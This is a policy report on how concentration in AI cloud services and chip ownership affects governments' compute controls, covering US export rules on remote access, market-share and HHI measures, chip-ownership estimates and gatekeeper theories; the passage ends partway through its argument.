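# Concentration in AI Cloud Services and Its Effect on Compute Controls

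## How AI computing power is sold, and what compute controls are

Compute is the computing power that specialised chips supply for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few cloud firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell most of the compute on the market, and many of the best-known AI services run on their machines. Governments have begun to take advantage of this concentration through compute controls, which are rules that use access to compute to monitor AI work, block it or attach conditions to it. The United States in particular has written rules that require firms selling AI chips, or time on them, to identify their customers, turn some away, or attach terms to the sale. Analysts disagree about whether these controls work better or worse when a few firms hold most of the chips. The answer depends largely on what a cloud firm sells, because a firm that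 rents out bare chips knows far less about its customers' work than one that sells answers from a finished model.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is almost all the computation AI models need. To train a model, developers repeatedly run data through it and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. They then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. The chip mentioned most often in discussions of the law is the H100, which the US company Nvidia released in 2022.

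Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so engineers connect many chips with fast links into a cluster that works on a single job. A data centre is the building that houses the clusters and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the most advanced models are produced in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips each, and that, with the technology of the time, the chips for a large training run had to be in the same place.

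Few developers can afford such a building. They would have to pay for it before they had a model, and power, land and cooling all cost less per chip at large scale, so most rent computing power instead. Some important developers are exceptions. Google and Meta develop AI in their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, grew in close partnership with cloud firms, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A compute provider usually means a firm that lets others use its AI chips remotely. Heim and colleagues extend the term to firms that mainly supply themselves, so that a technology company could not escape a rule by labelling its own AI work "internal".

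### Raw rental, managed platforms and model services

Cloud firms sell compute in three forms, which the trade knows as infrastructure, platform and software "as a service".

| Product | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who uses them, and for what | What the seller learns about the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rental (infrastructure as a service) | The compute provider | The provider maintains the machines; the customer installs and controls the software | The customer, for any program it likes, including training a new model | Billing details, number and type of chips, hours of use, volume of internet traffic |
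| Managed platform (platform as a service) | The compute provider | The provider, which also runs the software that schedules jobs | The customer, for its own data and code within the provider's tools | Billing and usage data, plus which tools the customer picks and which jobs it starts |
| Model service (software as a service) | The seller of the model, or a cloud firm that rents chips to it | The seller of the model | The seller's model uses the chips; the customer only sends requests and receives answers | Account details, and the requests and answers that pass through the seller's system |

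A provider that rents out raw computing power sees little more than how much computing and network traffic each customer uses. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that a cluster serving the public needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. A provider could therefore make a fair guess at whether a customer is training or serving a model. It could not learn what data the customer trained on without inspecting the customer's code and files, which customers have strong commercial reasons to keep private.

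Managed platforms vary in how much freedom they give customers over the hardware. Some give so much that, for the purposes of control, they hardly differ from raw rental. Heim and colleagues say their proposals should cover these platforms but not model services. Customers of a model service can pay to send a model many thousands of queries, but they get no chips on which to train a competing model.

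Users of a model service are also further removed from the chips than customers who rent chips directly. When a developer rents a cluster from a cloud firm and sells access to its own model, the cloud firm's customer is the developer. The model's users are customers of the developer alone, and the cloud firm may not know who they are. A rule that requires "the provider" to know "the customer" can therefore mean different things depending on whether it refers to the cloud firm and the developer or to the developer and its users.

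### Why governments reach for the chips

An AI model is built from data, algorithms and compute, and a government could in principle try to control any of them. Compute is easier to control than the other two because it comes from chips, which are physical objects. An exporter can decline to ship a chip, and a cloud provider can switch off a customer's access to it. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who holds a copy can make another at almost no cost, and the original owner may never notice.

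Heim, Anderljung and Belfield break this advantage down into four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since thousands of chips in one building use a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller or a state can keep them from particular users. They are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and their speed is published. Finally, the supply chain is narrow, and some steps depend on a single company.

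The argument applies best to the training of very large models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A dangerous model trained with as little compute as AlphaFold 2 would fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research. Better algorithms add to this problem by reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and colleagues concede both points, and recommend compute controls mainly for risks that come from a small number of models that need large amounts of compute.

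Renting weakens any control that applies only to chip exports, because a customer in another country can get the full benefit of a chip without importing it. But a provider can end a rental at short notice, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has already shipped.

### Two units, one for work and one for speed

Some AI rules set thresholds based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, so the total measures how much work the chips did. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above the European threshold and none above the American one as of March 2024.

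US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which rates the speed of a chip and so is closer to a speedometer. The formula multiplies the number of operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 performs about half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

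The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the export controls, introduced TPP in October 2023. Its earlier measure relied on the word "operations" without defining it, and exporters complained that they could not tell how to calculate the measure. When it made the change, BIS (2023) explained that the control on AI chips rates each chip individually. For a rule about data centres, which has to cover many chips together, BIS adds up their scores into an "aggregate TPP".

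### How US export control works

BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover exports from the United States, shipments of controlled goods between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip stays under US rules after it leaves the United States. Some transactions need a licence, which BIS grants on application. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets an exporter proceed without applying if it meets stated conditions. BIS also announces how it will treat applications. An applicant has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review" but should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial".

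Some licence requirements depend on the item and the country it is going to. Others depend on what the recipient will do with the item, and the exporter's liability then depends on whether it had "knowledge" of that use. BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise, and infers such awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. An exporter that strongly suspects where its chips will end up and deliberately avoids finding out therefore has knowledge. Criminal cases require wilfulness, which is a higher standard, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog.

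### What compute controls are for

Compute controls pursue three aims: visibility, denial and conditions. (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield use a broader scheme that also takes in subsidies, such as public computing centres for academics.)

Visibility means knowing who uses compute. Since 19 November 2026, when the BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an exclusion for recipients headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to National Law Review (2026). They don't block shipments, but BIS learns from them about chips it would otherwise be unable to track.

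Denial means stopping some users from getting computing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January, kept a presumption of denial for chips that a restricted customer wants delivered to a site abroad. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the presumption by ordering through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

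Conditions mean letting a user have compute on terms. The same January rule opened case-by-case review for exports to China itself of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter has to show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for the product as a result;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
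- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave;
- the recipient will run know-your-customer checks, meaning that it verifies who its own customers are, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The applicant must also hand over a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places. The list serves the aim of visibility, and real rules usually mix the aims in this way. Distinguishing them is still useful because a control can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a provider that accurately reports all its customers shows a government who is using its services without stopping anyone from using them.

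### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose a company based in Beijing rents 1,000 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre for 90 days. It rents only the hardware and installs its own software over the internet. The chips stay in Malaysia, in the possession of the firm that runs the data centre.

Deals like this have been a large business. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as US controls on China tightened. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in nearby countries. BIS (2026) said the purpose of the November 2026 rule was to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

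The rented cluster's aggregate TPP, the measure used in the law, is 15,832,000. This exceeds the November rule's threshold of 12,000,000, which 758 H100s are enough to pass. Over ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster's 1,000 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full 8-bit speed. No training job keeps chips at full speed. At 40 per cent of it, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough to train a substantial model but is below the European threshold.

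Customers can also rank differently on the two measures, because aggregate TPP does not account for how long the chips are rented. A company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below 12,000,000 TPP, yet it could do nearly three times as much computation as the Beijing company does with its thousand in 90 days.

The data centre's operator would know the name of the company or of the affiliate that signed the contract, its payments, the number of chips and the hours of use. It could not tell from this information alone whether the company was training a chatbot or modelling the weather. The rental involves no shipment to the company, whereas if it had asked to buy the same 1,000 chips for its own site in Malaysia, the exporter's application would have faced a presumption of denial.

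The operator of that data centre could be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, with sites across the world. It could also be a neocloud, a newer and smaller firm that mainly rents out AI chips, such as the American company CoreWeave, or a local Malaysian business. A US-headquartered operator would qualify for the exclusion from the Malaysian licence requirement and the local business would not, even though the chips would do the same work.

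## What is concentrated and how to measure it

The claim that a few firms run AI can mean that they collect most of the money spent on cloud services, own most of the AI chips, or run the leading models. It can also mean that the chips are in a few countries. These claims require different evidence, and each measure has a different leader. Amazon earns the most from cloud services, Google owns the most chips, and OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. Oxford researchers counted cloud locations with AI chips in 2023 and found the most in China. A government that picks the wrong measure could badly misjudge how much AI work its rules cover.

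### Cloud revenue

Each quarter, the analyst firm Synergy Research Group estimates business spending on cloud infrastructure, including raw infrastructure rental, managed platforms and hosted private cloud (machines that a provider runs for a single customer). TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's estimate of $167.7 billion for July to September 2026. Amazon had 26 per cent of this market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, for a combined top-three share of 61 per cent.

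A higher figure of 67 or 68 per cent also circulates for the same three firms, but it describes a narrower market. In the second quarter of 2026 they had 67 per cent of public cloud, which excludes hosted private cloud, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста*. Their shares of the whole market were 28, 20 and 15 per cent, or 63 together. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gave the 67 per cent as a share of all cloud infrastructure spending, beside individual shares that add up to 63. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q4 2025* had likewise given 68 per cent, though Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put the shares for that quarter at 28, 21 and 14, which also add up to 63. The big three lost about two points between the second quarter of 2026 and the next, when they had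 61 per cent, but the loss looks like six points if the starting figure is CRN's 67.

Analysts' estimates also differ. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the top three providers' combined share at 63 per cent, while Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reported an Omdia estimate of 66 per cent. Differences in method probably explain gaps of two or three points between sources.

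The larger problem is that most of this revenue has little to do with AI. Synergy attributes about a third of the market to AI-specific services, and the rest comes from services such as ordinary data storage and website hosting. Synergy also ranks OpenAI and Anthropic among cloud providers, based on part of their business. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, so the total may count income from some chips twice, once as rent and once as sales of Claude.

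### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A top-three share of 61 per cent could describe three firms of similar size or one giant with two tiny rivals. Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to tell such cases apart. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the three largest providers account for almost all of the cloud market's score.

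| Firm | Share, Q3 2025 (%) | Points | Share, Q3 2026 (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29 | 841 | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 400 | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 13 | 169 | 16 | 256 |
| Sum | 62 | 1,410 | 61 | 1,293 |

(Synergy's own total for 2025 is 63 per cent; the difference comes from rounding.)

The leaders' contribution to the index fell by 117 points, although their combined share hardly moved, because Amazon lost three percentage points of market share and Google gained three, which made the leaders more equal. Among the smaller firms, the French trade site ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each, SpaceX at 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. Together they add 49 points. If no other firm has more than 2 per cent, the remaining 24 per cent of the market can add at most 48 points, so the full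 index for the third quarter of 2026 is between 1,342 and 1,390. Rounding in the published shares could shift that range by about 60 points either way.

The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission use the index to judge mergers. Their 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the agencies consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. Cloud services fall in the middle of the moderate range. Under the agencies' 2010 guidelines, which set the thresholds at 1,500 and 2,500, the same market would have counted as unconcentrated.

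The definition of the market matters about as much as the choice of guidelines. If the top three providers split their 67 per cent of public cloud in the same proportions as their share of the whole market, they would contribute about 1,590 points in public cloud, compared with 1,409 in the whole market that quarter. In any case, the thresholds are meant to flag mergers that might raise prices or weaken competition, not to mark a level at which a government can control compute.

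### Who owns the chips

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates who owns AI chips, which is closer to what compute controls are about. Epoch AI infers the total number of chips sold largely from chipmakers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. To add up different chips, it converts each into H100-equivalents based on its top speed on 8-bit numbers.

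Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs, which it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. This figure excludes chips smuggled into China and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as the thousand chips in Malaysia in the earlier example.

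The total for the five firms is probably more reliable than the split between them. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI compute. It has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't publish what each one buys. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, which it adjusts for what each company has spent since.

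Chip ownership may well be no more concentrated than cloud revenue. The 71 per cent figure for chips covers five firms, while the 61 per cent figure for cloud revenue covers three. Google has about 25 per cent of the chips and Meta about 10, which leaves 36 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If those three hold equal shares, the top-three share of chips is 49 per cent. If one of them holds as much as Google, the top-three share could reach 61 per cent. On the same assumptions, the five firms contribute between about 1,160 and 1,470 points to the HHI.

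### Who runs the leading models

For model services, the closest comparable evidence is how much compute developers use, whether or not they own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five leading developers in December 2025. Its ranges are wide because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other work.

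| Developer | Compute used, Dec 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the time, assuming chips take three months to install. The leading developers therefore used a little under 40 per cent of working AI compute. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were operating and the share is about half.

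These numbers are at best a rough guide to model services. OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute to answer users and the rest for research and training. The estimates also exclude the chips that cloud firms use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add about a quarter to each total. The estimates do show that a lot of AI compute goes to other work, including the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Facebook and Instagram.

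### Where the chips stand

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map cloud AI compute by country. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed each provider's cloud regions (groups of linked data centres in one area) and recorded which of five types of Nvidia chip a customer could rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

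They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only eight American regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then the most powerful chip. Most Chinese regions with AI chips offered the V100, a 2017 model.

The researchers use "Compute North" for countries with A100 or H100 chips, which are suited to training. These were the United States, China and 15 others, of which all but India are in the richer "Global North". The "Compute South" was 13 countries with only V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for running finished models. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", where the six providers had no AI chips.

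Providers concentrate their best chips in a few large sites partly because training can happen far from the customer. A developer in Brazil loses little by training a model in Virginia. A voice assistant, however, becomes irritating if each answer has to cross an ocean, so providers place weaker chips closer to users. A country can therefore host a lot of AI and still have little influence over how anyone builds it.

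The census has serious limits as a measure of capacity. It counts a region with fifty chips the same as one with fifty thousand, and the cloud firms keep the real numbers confidential. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs, neoclouds and companies' private clusters, and it became outdated quickly. In October 2023, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had only V100s, and Malaysia had a single region. All four countries now fall under the US licence requirement of November 2026.

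Weighting by capacity changes the ranking. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China hosted about 15 per cent. That dataset is incomplete too. The paper puts China's share at about 40 per cent in early 2022 but says missing data could explain that peak. Cloud revenue is more spread out across countries than supercomputer performance. ServerNews puts the US share at 44 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

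The Oxford team later repeated the census with nine providers and found specialised AI data centres in 32 countries, The Decoder reports. American companies ran 87 of these hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. US and Chinese firms therefore operated about 95 per cent of the hubs in that comparison, many of them abroad.

### Three cases that the statistics handle badly

Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them, so it would count these chips as the neocloud's. Revenue statistics can count income from the same chips at both firms. Both methods are valid, but only Microsoft holds the final customer's account, so a rule that applies to chip owners could require the neocloud to identify customers whose names it never had.

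Large developers also spread their work across several clouds. OpenAI has used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that the developer xAI built for itself. No provider can calculate a customer's total use from its own records. Market shares don't show this total either, because they describe sellers. To identify the largest users, a government would have to combine reports from several providers under the same customer name.

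Meta is the opposite case. At the end of 2025 it had no cloud business, so its share was zero by cloud revenue, but it owned about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. Checks on cloud customers would not cover those chips. A rule would have to apply to Meta's own projects, which is why Heim and colleagues count such firms as compute providers. Google is partly in the same position. It says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division and the rest to DeepMind, search, advertising and other internal work.

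### Rising or falling

Synergy's estimate of the top three providers' combined share rose from 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 to 63 per cent two years later. It stayed near that level until mid-2026, then fell back to 61 per cent. The drop is about the same size as the 3 per cent share of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI and began selling cloud services only in 2026. The HHI shows a clearer decline because Amazon has been losing share to Google.

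Neoclouds account for part of the change. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* reports that their revenue tripled in a year to more than $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and forecasts almost $180 billion for 2030. CoreWeave had revenue of more than $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and its 2 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $3.4 billion. Nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers by mid-2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high*. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profit and some to merge, which would reverse part of the trend.

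Chip ownership appears to be moving the other way, since the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The trends differ partly because they cover different periods. The ownership series stops before 2026, and the top three's revenue share was also rising for most of the time it covers. The two measures also treat Oracle differently. Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Epoch counts Oracle among its five hyperscalers, so that spending raises the ownership figure, but any share of cloud revenue Oracle gains reduces the share left for the rest of the market, including the top three.

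Early signs suggest that chip ownership could shift away from cloud firms. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, chips that Google would previously have kept and rented out. xAI's Colossus sites already held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If developers buy more of their own chips, cloud firms will hold fewer of them, but the chips will not necessarily be in smaller blocks or in other countries.

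Compute use is becoming more concentrated among the leading developers. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing faster still. In a hypothetical example from Epoch, two developers that start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year would double their share in two and a half years.

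The country-level evidence is too patchy to establish a firm trend. The US share of the cloud market increased in the first half of 2026, but Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were also among the fastest-growing markets. Chips can therefore be spreading to new countries even while the US, the largest host, grows faster than the world as a whole.

### Coverage

For compute controls, the most useful measure is coverage, the share of relevant compute held by providers that a given control reaches. Relevant compute usually means compute in large blocks, because rules on advanced training need not cover a few chips at a university. Whether a control legally reaches a provider depends on where the chips are, where the provider has its headquarters, and what the rule requires of either.

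Coverage can change independently of the HHI. If the American hyperscalers split into fifty American firms, the HHI would fall sharply and the US government's coverage would stay the same, although it would have many more firms to supervise. If Alibaba and Amazon swapped market shares, the US government would lose coverage of a large part of the market with no change in the HHI.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues regard territory as the most enforceable basis for control, since a state can act directly against a building within its borders. A state can also exert control abroad through a company's nationality. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American law enforcement demand data from US companies wherever their data centres are. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted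 by investment.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI supercomputer performance US law could reach. In March 2025, three quarters of that performance was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, which leaves 10 per cent elsewhere. If US companies ran about half of that 10 per cent, US law could reach around 80 per cent of the total, based on either where the computers are or the nationality of the company running them. The datasets measure different things, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Policymakers still need this kind of estimate, and market shares do not provide it.

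A control that works through cloud customers covers less compute than the hyperscalers own. The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of AI compute, but Meta's 10 per cent serves no outside customers, and neither does about half of Google's 25 per cent. Subtracting these leaves about 49 per cent, and the true share is lower because Microsoft and Amazon also keep some chips for their own use. A law that required cloud firms to check their customers would miss at least about 30 per cent of the compute these five companies own.

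High coverage can also leave a lot of compute uncontrolled. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, a control that reached 95 per cent of them would miss a million, enough for a thousand clusters the size of the one the Beijing company rented in Malaysia. That remainder matters more to a government that wants to deny compute to particular companies than to one that only wants to know who runs the very largest projects. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the control would miss.

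## The argument that a few large firms make control easier

A government with a small staff can still reach most AI compute if a few firms hold most of it. That is the appeal of concentration for anyone who wants compute controls, and the full argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI needs compute in amounts that only a few firms supply.
2. Those firms know who their large customers are.
3. They can refuse a customer or cut one off.
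4. They are within the legal reach of the state that wants the control.
5. Supervising a few firms costs less than supervising many.

If all five are true, a government can learn about most advanced AI work, and stop some of it, by giving orders to a few companies.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the case at greatest length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They observe that most data centres outside China that can train large models belong to a few cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If these firms had to identify their customers and report heavy use, a government would know who was using the chips as well as who owned them. The paper's nineteen authors, who come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities, disagree about which controls would be desirable. A month later, Heim and colleagues worked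 out the idea in detail for cloud firms. Lennart Heim is a lead author of both papers, so they are one line of research rather than two independent endorsements.

### Three older theories

Governments made private firms police other people's conduct long before AI, and scholars in several fields have asked when this works. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied laws that hold one party liable for failing to prevent another's misconduct, such as rules that make accountants and lawyers answer for their clients' frauds. He called this gatekeeper liability when the private party can disrupt the misconduct by withholding its cooperation. A cloud firm can do this, since a developer without chips cannot train a model. The threat of a penalty gives the firm a reason to turn down business it would otherwise want. But a client whom one accountant turns away can try another. Gatekeeper liability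 is therefore effective only if the other gatekeepers also refuse, which is easier to arrange with five firms than with two hundred.

Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes a more active version, in which firms write a right of inspection into their contracts and then pressure or punish those who break the rules. Van Loo thinks this could help regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme would give private firms broad authority with no accountability.

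Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017) treats regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target and an intermediary. In their account, intermediaries monitor targets and supply expertise that the regulator lacks, as well as refusing business. For compute, the intermediary is the cloud firm and the target is the developer. Heim and colleagues value this arrangement because governments otherwise depend on developers' reports about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to conceal information. The regulator can check those reports against a cloud firm's records.

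The model does not work when the intermediary and the target are the same company. Google trains its own models on its own chips, so its records of that work are a form of self-reporting. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a follow-up by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, emphasises how intermediaries are selected and by whom. Cloud firms became the intermediaries for AI because they could build data centres cheaply at large scale, not because anyone chose them for their ability to enforce rules.

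Farrell and Newman's (2019) theory of "weaponized interdependence" comes closest to the argument about concentration. International networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most of the others already are. A state with authority over the hubs can collect the information that passes through them, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. In compute controls, the panopticon effect corresponds to visibility and the chokepoint effect to denial.

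A state may be able to monitor a network without being able to cut others off from it, or the reverse. Their example of a network that allows both is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its allies could read SWIFT's traffic and exclude banks from it, but the United States needed its allies' agreement because SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. In addition to a central position in the network, a state therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hubs and laws that let it use them.

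Rented compute fits this theory only in part. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, and would lose contact with them if it left. A developer that moves from Amazon to CoreWeave may have to rewrite some software, but its new chips work just as well if everyone else stays with Amazon. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets that have many suppliers and don't need network infrastructure, and chip rental somewhat resembles such a market. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as an advantage over others in "a contained system". Cloud compute is contained only to the extent that customers lack other suppliers.

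### Few firms can supply enough compute

The amount of compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, according to Sastry and colleagues. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing by a factor of about 40 to 90. Developers made up the difference by spending far more, largely on bigger clusters. Few sites can house such clusters. Only around 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and most large data centres held ordinary servers rather than AI supercomputers.

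Better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken this premise over time, and practical methods of splitting a training run between several sites would too. If, hypothetically, the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, which a great many firms could supply.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, for as long as extra compute keeps improving models. This helps a government that wants to know who is building the leading models at any given time, but does little for one that wants to permanently keep certain people from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen. Over time, more and smaller providers can supply the compute needed for that ability, even if the leading developers still depend on the largest firms.

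### Providers know their large customers

Heim and colleagues focus on customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider has few customers of that size, so it can investigate each one closely and leave the rest alone. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield add that checks limited to direct buyers of large amounts of compute would barely affect consumers' privacy.

A customer can, however, split its work among several providers to make its computing use look smaller. Concentration helps counter this tactic because a regulator has fewer customer lists to combine. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that the lists are easier to combine.

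Concentration helps less against hidden ownership. A customer may sign the contract through a subsidiary or a shell company, and a large provider can't identify that company's shareholders any more easily than a small provider can. It can pay for more investigators, but it also has more accounts to investigate. So the premise that a large provider knows its customers is fairly safe for the name on a large contract, but much less safe for who will benefit from the work.

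### Providers can cut customers off

Providers can end a rental, and Heim and colleagues note that they already suspend accounts routinely. It is less certain that providers will be willing to cut off customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that the profit motive gives providers a reason to grant access too freely, and would prefer regulators to decide who may have compute and providers to carry out the decision.

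This solves only part of the problem, because a regulator cannot rule on a customer it has never heard of, and the provider still chooses how hard to look and what to report. Gatekeeper liability could change that choice, but only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the profit on the contract. Concentration raises that chance, because the same number of inspectors can examine each of five firms far more often than each of two hundred.

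A cut-off can also come too late. Once a customer has trained a model, it can copy the weights to another machine and run the model with a small fraction of the compute that training took. Cutting off access is therefore most useful before or during training. It can also work afterward against a service with a huge number of users, which needs thousands of chips to answer them all, but a customer that wants the model for its own use needs far fewer.

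### The law reaches the providers

This premise largely holds for the United States, whose law could reach roughly 80 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. But a government with jurisdiction over a provider may still lack the legal power to give it a particular order. US export law, for example, was developed to control shipments rather than rentals.

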